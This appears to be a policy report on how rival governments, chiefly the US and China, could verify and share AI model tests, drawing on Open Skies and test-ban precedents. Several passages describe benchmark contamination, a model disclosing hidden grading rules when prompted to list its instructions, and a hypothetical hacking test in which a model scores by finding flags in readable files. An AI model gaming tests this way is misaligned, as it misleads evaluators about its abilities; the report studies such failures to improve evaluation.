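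Finding secret data centres requires knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track them under an agreement that sets a threshold of computing power. It covers specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers hardware inventories modelled on those states submit to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krawec rates their feasibility as low today because no international body has the power to demand them. The agency also checks states' declarations against its own inspections and outside information, so a false inventory would have to be consistent with both to go undetected.

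Much of that evidence could come from people. A large AI project employs many staff, some of whom might report a violation or contradict one another in interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies might also detect a model much stronger than the declared one through its effects on the economy or the armed forces. Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI research and hacking, may be hard to detect.

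Some agreements may not need a search for hidden models. If the dispute is about whether a publicly available model helps people build weapons, the visitor needs to know that it tested the model the public uses. It would need to search for other models only if the host claimed to have nothing more dangerous.

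## Pooling test results without spoiling the tests

When an agreed test ends, the host and the visitor both have a signed log of what the model did, and they have to decide how much of it other governments may see. Article IX of the Open Skies Treaty gave every member the right to copies of the photographs, but a test log is harder to share because its contents can spoil the next test, or readers can learn from it how to attack a computer. No rival states are known to pool AI test results, so the arrangements here are hypothetical except where they come from a named source.

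### What each layer reveals

A test result has several layers, and a state can release some of them without the others.

| Layer | What another state could check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against an agreed limit | Almost nothing | Little beyond the verdict |
| Score with its uncertainty | Whether the score supports the verdict and roughly fits the state's own tests | How strong the model is |
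| Result of each task | The arithmetic, and where two evaluators disagree | Which kinds of task the model is good at |
| Full transcripts | Grading errors, software faults and signs that the model recognised the test | Working methods, and usually the text of the tasks |
| Tasks and answers | Whether the test measures what it should, by running it on other models | The test itself, which developers can then train on |

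Sharing the uncertainty in a test score is useful too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89. A government that knows this will not give much weight to a rival model's score of 87.

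Sharing the result of each task probably strikes the best balance between usefulness and secrecy. An evaluator can number the tasks instead of describing them, so a list of 500 passes and failures reveals little about the tests. Two institutes that ran the same tasks could still use the list to make a paired comparison, which narrows the margin of error. Transcripts reveal much more because they normally begin with the task.

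### How a disclosed test loses its meaning

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the data a model learns from. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens: developers collect web pages that contain the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and some add test questions on purpose to get a better score. Paraphrased and translated questions cause the same problem, and a search for identical wording misses them.

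*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment with four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in the original, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, the mathematics test from the 2024 pilot.

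The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so a developer can evidently keep most of this material out of its training data.

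Secret scoring rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, is to write a harmony in the style of Bach. A hidden program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention these ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. This matters for a certified harness because the visiting evaluators would have read its scoring rules.

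The same model solved 83.8 per cent of 89 programming tasks, but only 68.0 per cent after other researchers slightly changed the requirements or the starting code. The new versions may also have been somewhat harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. In a test of dangerous abilities, a leak could instead make the score falsely low.

ISED recommends keeping part of each test secret. If a model does much better on the public part than on the secret part, it has probably seen the public questions. But this comparison can fail. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one it had never seen. An evaluator who compared the two halves would have found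 no gap and concluded that nothing was wrong.

The effect was weaker in another experiment, where the model trained on exact copies of half the questions in a logic puzzle test. Its score rose 11.5 points on those questions and 6.5 on the rest, so comparing the two halves would have revealed part of the problem. Even when only four in every 10,000 training items were reworded MuSR questions, scores on unseen questions rose by 10 or 11 points.

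Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the standard filters on reworded questions they had found in one model's training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent. Outsiders cannot rely on detecting contamination afterwards either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method of detecting it.

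New questions offer better protection. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question and asked three leading models to guess its wording. A model can rarely do this unless it has seen the question. The models guessed correctly far less often on newly generated problems than on existing tests. It would probably help if different people wrote the released tasks and the new ones for a secret reserve, because the gains in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments mostly did not carry over to related tests.

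### When the results themselves are dangerous

Some results are dangerous even if the evaluator never uses the test again. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular router, anyone who reads the transcript can use it to attack that router until the maker fixes the flaw. If the tasks imitate the computers that run a country's power grid, a record of which attacks worked shows where the grid is weak.

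A transcript has no equivalent of the Open Skies resolution limit, because a single line among thousands may contain the whole method.

ISED suggests different releases for the public, for trusted parties such as governments, and for developers who need to fix the problem. The public would learn how evaluators built and checked a set of dangerous questions, and might see some invented examples, but would not see the questions themselves. Evaluators could securely share successful ways around a model's safeguards with its developer or with members of the Network. China and Russia would probably get only the public version.

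### Ways to release more, and what they cost

A visitor can keep its tasks secret until the test is over and reveal some of them afterwards. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, because evaluators' results are otherwise hard to trust.

The visitor must then give the host a separate fingerprint, or hash, for each task before the test, because the host could check a single fingerprint for the whole set only by seeing every task. The visitor should also add a long random string to each task before computing its fingerprint, so that the host cannot identify a short task by guessing it and checking the fingerprint. The main drawback is that opened tasks are of little further use, so the visitor has to keep paying people to write new ones. The host also cannot tell from a fingerprint whether a task was fair.

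The parties could set up a reading room where foreign analysts study dangerous transcripts under supervision and leave without copies. This protects long programs and tables of data quite well, but an expert can remember a short method, which may be the most dangerous part of a transcript from a biological test.

A state could also release transcripts with the dangerous passages removed. If it had fingerprinted every line beforehand, other governments could confirm that it had changed nothing else. But they could not tell whether the missing lines were dangerous or merely embarrassing, so a few of their analysts might need to read the full version in the reading room and check the reason for each cut.

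Delaying publication can protect some secrets. The parties might publish the score at once but hold the transcripts until software makers have fixed the flaws they reveal and the evaluator has retired the tasks. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the transcripts would come too late to influence its release. Delay does not help with a method for making a pathogen, which is just as dangerous a year later. Recipients can also pass the material on, as Russia feared when it asked Open Skies members not to share data with Washington.

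States could take turns writing the tasks, so that no government always has the answers. A state's tasks should never count towards the scores of its own developers, who might have seen them. With only two rivals, each would write the other's test, and a state that wanted its rival's model to look dangerous could make the tasks too easy. Running a few old reference models on the same tasks would expose this, because models that both sides know to be weak would score high. The reference models would also make scores on different sets of tasks roughly comparable, but the parties would have to pay for the extra runs.

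### A disputed score

In the earlier example, 500 hacking tasks are drawn from 5,000 sealed ones. Suppose the two sides have agreed that a model that scores 30 per cent or more needs extra safeguards before release. The host's model solves 180 of the 500 tasks, or 36 per cent. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the whole plausible range is above 30 per cent. The visitor announces that the model needs the safeguards.

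The host objects because the task-level results show that the model did unusually well on one type of server, and the host suspects that the model found the hidden strings there without breaking in. The visitor opens all 180 solved tasks in a reading room, where the host's experts check them against the fingerprints. In 40 of the tasks, the string was in a file that anyone could read.

The host wants to count these 40 tasks as failures, which would reduce the score to 28 per cent (140 ÷ 500). The visitor says the tasks tested nothing and should be excluded, which would give 30.4 per cent (140 ÷ 460). Both treatments are reasonable, but the resulting scores fall on opposite sides of the limit.

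The visitor also points out that the host has checked only solved tasks, which could only lower the score. They open 80 of the 320 failed tasks, chosen at random, and find four correct answers that the scoring program had rejected. If the other failures are similar, about 16 of the 320 were successes. The score is now 31 or 34 per cent, depending on how the two sides treat the 40 faulty tasks, with a margin of about 5 points either way.

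The visitor concludes that the model is over the limit. The host replies that this is unproven, because the plausible range still includes scores below 30. Both have read the same transcripts and done the arithmetic correctly. They could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing beforehand how to treat faulty tasks, and whether the score or the whole range had to be above 30.

The dispute also used up 260 tasks. At that rate, the visitor's 5,000 tasks would last for about 19 disputes, but only if the opened tasks revealed nothing to developers about the sealed ones. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that developers could learn something about the sealed tasks this way.

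### The secret American yardstick

The other side can raise a dispute like this only if it knows the limit and the score. The United States has chosen to keep its tests of hacking ability much more private. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that requires a classified process for these tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

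The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the framework is unclassified, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

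After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

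Some of this secrecy is sensible because it keeps the tasks usable, and a developer that knew the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it. But the government could describe its metrics and how it estimates uncertainty without revealing the tasks. CAISI already offers a public template for evaluation reports, which the Canadian guidance cites.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch its errors. The paper proposes using US government-funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres might reassure American companies, but Chinese officials would hardly consider them independent, since several work for the Department of Defense. Under the present arrangement, a foreign government may not learn whether a model exceeded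 the threshold.

### One seismic signal, several verdicts

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is far more open. Its 307 certified facilities measure seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity to detect nuclear explosions. A data centre in Vienna sends the recordings and its own analyses to member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

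On 6 February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) compares the evidence. The American government, the test-ban treaty's organisation (CTBTO) and the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR all reported a small seismic signal at 9:18 GMT on the day of the alleged test. American officials called it an explosion, but NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found that the signal resembled an explosion in some respects, but that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. Satellite pictures were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

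CTBTO (2026) explained that its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that the 2020 events were far smaller. The American official had also accused China of muffling its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang cites an estimate that this reduces the apparent size of an explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne explosion could then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes, so the pooled data could not rule out a muffled test.

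Two CTBTO statements show how much the choice of layer matters. On 6 February it said its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February it gave the time and location of two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not determine their cause from this data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes both statements. They are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have assumed that the instruments had recorded nothing.

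Sharing the data therefore produced agreement that something had happened, but not on what it was. Sharing still had some value, because a third country could examine the American claim and say publicly that the evidence was inconclusive. Pooled AI results would probably work similarly, although governments would argue less if the evaluator also published a detection limit, the weakest dangerous ability its test could reliably find.

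The test-ban treaty provides more ways to investigate a disputed event, but members cannot use them until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. The AI counterpart would be a right to demand a second run with new tasks. In the example above, another 1,500 sealed tasks would reduce the margin of error to about 2 points if the tasks and the grading were sound. This would settle the dispute unless the true score was very close to 30. The host would have to accept this right before the first test, because it would have a strong reason to refuse after a bad result.

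## Whether rival states would accept such an arrangement

Many governments would have reasons to refuse even a first test, most obviously that the visiting evaluator works for a government that wants to outcompete the host. A host that has just received a bad result also has a reason to refuse a second test.

### Evaluators who work for one side

CAISI and the NSA serve American interests, and a Chinese government evaluator would serve China's. Critics can fairly object that no procedure makes such bodies neutral.

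Arms control has often worked without neutral people. Military units carried out much of the work on Open Skies flights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a more intrusive case under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors on both sides did not need to be impartial, because they had to establish only one fact, whether a truck carried a banned missile, and their hosts could look at the same truck.

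An AI test could similarly rely on partisans to take the measurements. If a visitor altered a score, the signed log and the random rechecks would probably expose it. Procedures offer much less protection against bias in choosing what to test.

Suppose an American and a Chinese model each give harmful help on 20 per cent of the tasks in a test made up equally of hacking and fraud. The American model helps with 5 per cent of the hacking tasks and 35 per cent of the fraud tasks, and the Chinese model does the reverse. An American evaluator that tests only hacking will report a harmful help rate of 35 per cent for the Chinese model and 5 per cent for the American one. A Chinese evaluator that tests only fraud will report the opposite. Both reports are accurate, and an inspector could honestly sign both logs.

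The Open Skies Treaty allowed this kind of bias, because the observing Party chose the route and naturally flew over the bases that worried it. This did little harm, since nobody assumed that pictures of ten bases represented all of Russia. But many readers will take an AI test score as a judgment of the whole model.

Unlike a photograph of a tank depot, a test score can also drive away a company's customers. A few days before a November 2026 conference in Wuzhen, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). After that order, a Chinese official may well suspect that the next American evaluation is meant to protect American companies.

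Rivals could limit the bias by agreeing on a list of subjects in advance, with each side choosing half, and running the whole list on both countries' models. They would need a separate rule for selective public statements, such as a right for either government to publish the remaining scores if the other published a figure from a test. Open Skies members had no such right because only state agencies could have the images. The rule would not stop a minister from exaggerating, but it would let journalists check the claim against the other scores.

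Partisanship can make tests for dangerous abilities more thorough. A visiting state that suspects a rival's model is dangerous has a strong reason to elicit its full ability, whereas the host has a reason to test it less thoroughly. The visitor's incentive reverses when the tests compare whose models are better, because underestimating a foreign model makes the visitor's own industry look further ahead. An agreement would therefore be easier to defend if it covered dangerous abilities and left out rankings.

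### What each government stands to gain

The United States would probably gain the least at present, because it can already test open Chinese models while its own best models are private. Like the Soviet Union in 1955, it has more to hide than its rival. Access to unreleased Chinese models would still be useful to the United States, and much more useful if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

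In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the plan was to put American best practices and values in place and "roll those out to the world". In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thinks this way is more likely to offer China an American test than to design one with China.

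Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* why the state ahead in AI might refuse even a well-designed arrangement. If a large lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, giving the rival early warning weakens that advantage. Mutual warning appeals to both sides only when each expects the race to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a monopoly. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials argue safety talks benefit even the leading state, because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably make the same argument about the United States.

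China would gain a direct look at private American models, and a say in the methods. A result that foreign governments accepted might also help its companies sell abroad. But China would be showing its abilities to the country that restricts its supply of chips. In the week of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas. Beijing could reasonably fear that a high score for hacking might lead to further controls, and that a poor score for safeguards might lead to a ban on the product.

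States without frontier models would expose nothing of their own and could receive results they could not produce themselves. Smaller Open Skies members were in a similar position. The main risk for states without frontier models is that the two powers would share results only with each other, or press everyone else to choose between an American and a Chinese test. A few of these states could help with the testing. Singapore, for example, has run many of the Network's joint tests and could host one between rivals.

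The models also belong to companies. Open Skies governments opened airspace that they controlled, but developers currently give Washington access to unreleased models voluntarily. Washington would need a new law or the developer's agreement to let a rival's evaluator test a model. A developer would want to know who pays if its secrets leak, and why it should carry the risk for a diplomatic benefit. China would also have to deal with its companies' commercial secrets, although it may find it easier to give those companies orders.

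### What a quota of tests could mean

The Open Skies Treaty limited both the number of flights and how far each could go. An AI testing agreement would likewise need to limit both the number of tests and the size of each. A test of 500 tasks uses up to 1.25 billion tokens at 2.5 million tokens per task, and up to 25 billion at 50 million per task. Two governments that each promised "two tests a year" could therefore be promising very different amounts of scrutiny.

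What counts as a fair exchange is also unclear when one side has more models. Suppose developers in state A have six models above an agreed level of ability and developers in state B have three. If each state may test two models a year, B tests a third of A's models and A tests two-thirds of B's. If each state may instead run one test for every three models the other has, B runs two tests and A runs one. B could call the first rule unfair, and A could call the second unfair. Counting models also invites manipulation, since a developer can release a slightly retrained version under a new name. The testing state should probably choose which model to test, as the observing Party chose its route under Open Skies, so that the host cannot offer its weakest.

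Dunay and colleagues suggested a different quota when NATO's growth was making the distribution of flights more lopsided. Every Open Skies member, including NATO allies, would accept a small number of flights on an equal basis, with some allowance for size and military strength. Members could add a limited number of flights at short notice for crises and other special purposes. In an AI version, each side might allow one routine test a year and a few more after a serious incident. The routine tests would keep staff and equipment ready and make a request for an extra test look less like an accusation.

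No formula can settle how many inspections are enough. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's language. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspections.

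The two states do not have to give each other the same kind of access, as the bargain over the taxi option showed. The United States might, for example, allow a test of one private model in return for access to several unreleased Chinese ones, though neither government has proposed this.

### Official contact between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI, but mostly in general terms. At a May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

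Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, but the Chinese State Council's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it "AI". Since the two governments described a one-page agreement differently, they would need to write the definitions in a test harness with great care.

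In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

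Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but he announced nothing about testing. The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue for November, but as of early December neither appears to have reported holding it. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

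Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than letting a rival test a model. Officials could do it by trading public documents, and the people named in these reports are finance and trade officials, not evaluators. The exchange could still lead to more technical work, because people who discuss methods soon ask whether two teams would get the same score.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, also set a limit on talks, writing in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions fit Daley's point that a side expecting to fall behind may welcome shared warning more than the side in the lead does. But Xi risks little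 by calling for coordination until someone asks to test a Chinese model.

### The proposals from other governments

In a joint statement on 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of AI models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The statement says that qualified outside experts should assess each model, with enough access to judge its risks. It also says that governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can obtain evaluations they trust. Finally, it asks UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance.

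The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The call for mandatory testing therefore did not come from the United States or China, the two countries whose models matter most. The demand for trusted evaluations in every region is closest to the Open Skies idea of shared results, but a government could meet it by publishing a summary.

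On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks are the part relevant to testing. A private auditor, a national evaluator or an international body could carry them out, and a rival state would have very different reasons to believe each one. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a statement signed only by willing states. But Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

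### Other ways to organise the testing

A standing inspectorate would address the neutrality objection more directly than Open Skies did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with continuous monitoring of computing power and inspections when something looks wrong. They want certain anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments rarely demand one when the suspect has a powerful protector. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that could grow out of the Network. Only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

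Such a body could serve countries that have no evaluator of their own. But its members would still have to agree on what to test, and both powers would have to trust its staff with their secrets. Chip access is also an awkward incentive for China, which is building its own chips and would see the agency as part of an American embargo. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the United States and China would agree to a treaty. Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington would not agree to one at present.

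Daley examines an arrangement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request access if it found a discrepancy. Daley presents this as a demanding case to analyse, not a model to copy, and says a real system would also have to include other countries that host chips.

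The arrangement measures a physical quantity, so it resembles the painted bars more closely than a test harness does. It would also help reveal undeclared models. But it covers only how much computing went into a model, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, because training methods improve and some models gain abilities from extra computing after training. Daley also describes a feedback loop that would affect model tests. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restriction leaves doubts, and opponents at home use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

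Third, allies could accept one another's tests and leave their rivals out. They could share more, since they worry less about theft, and the Network has already done much of the groundwork. This would save companies from repeating the same test in ten countries, but the results would not convince the Chinese government.

| Arrangement | Best suited to | Main weakness between rivals |
|---|---|---|
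| Open Skies model | A few states with capable evaluators and a specific dispute | Each side can choose tests and publish results selectively |
| International inspectorate | Serving many states, including those without evaluators | Both powers must hand secrets to a new body |
| Bilateral secretariat | Warning of large training runs | It does not measure what a model can do |
| Acceptance among allies | Avoiding repeated tests | Rivals have no reason to believe the results |

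These arrangements could work together. If one side declared a training run, the other would know that a new model was coming, and an agreed test could then show what the model can do. An inspectorate could use a harness that national evaluators had certified. But if the two powers refuse an international body, the Open Skies model is more practical because it can start with two existing evaluators.

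### Smaller first steps

Hungary and Romania signed their own Open Skies agreement on 11 May 1991, ten months before the larger treaty was signed. Relations between them were strained, partly over the large Hungarian minority in Romania, and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact threatened to make them worse. Romania proposed a bilateral agreement in 1990. Hungary at first preferred to save the wider negotiations, but agreed in January 1991, when the Soviet Union was blocking them. According to Dunay and colleagues, the negotiators wrote the main text in three days and eight annexes in another two and a half.

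Hungary and Romania could each make four flights a year over the other, none longer than three hours or 1,200 kilometres. They used aircraft they already owned and required no certification procedure. France supplied double cameras, so each side could keep an original film. On 29 June 1991 they held a demonstration flight and invited everyone in the Open Skies negotiations to watch. A Romanian plane had to pass over some sites up to four times because its navigation equipment was obsolete, and a fault in the camera's focus spoiled some pictures. By the end of 1998 they had made more than 30 flights, which cost Hungary about €5,000 each.

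The demonstration was useful partly because it exposed faults, which the two sides could admit and fix because nobody's security depended on the pictures. The trial flights under the Open Skies Treaty served the same purpose for almost ten years.

The precedent is limited because Hungary and Romania both wanted to join the West and had good reason to show that they could cooperate. The Hungarian air force had also flown the same type of aircraft as Romania for decades, so its inspectors needed less than three hours to check the Romanian plane. American and Chinese evaluators have less in common, but they could start with an open-weight model and public test software that both already know.

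Some possible first steps have supporters, while others are inferences from the Open Skies record:

| Step | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Regular talks before a crisis | Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis* |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, who expected it to happen |
| Joint technical trials before treaty talks, at first through parallel national or unofficial exercises | Daley, for systems that monitor training |
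| Joint test of open-weight models | Inference from the 1991 demonstration flight |
| Trial certification of a harness | Inference from the German trial of 1997 |
| One test of a private model on the host's computers | Inference from the taxi option |

Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for joint trials. Its members spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used some of these ideas. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

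A joint test of open-weight models could measure national bias. Suppose an American and a Chinese evaluator each test one model from each country on the same 500 tasks. The American evaluator scores the American model at 60 per cent and the Chinese model at 50. The Chinese evaluator scores them at 54 and 56. The American model leads by 10 points in the first test and trails by 2 in the second, a discrepancy of 12 points. If one evaluator's test setup were only harder, it would lower both models' scores and leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. The standard error of the discrepancy is about 4.4 points if the four scores are independent, so chance alone would rarely produce one this large.

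The discrepancy might have an innocent cause. Each team probably knows its own country's models better and writes prompts that suit them. The two teams could exchange prompts, rerun the test and see whether the discrepancy shrinks. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model, and either could stop after the first trial.
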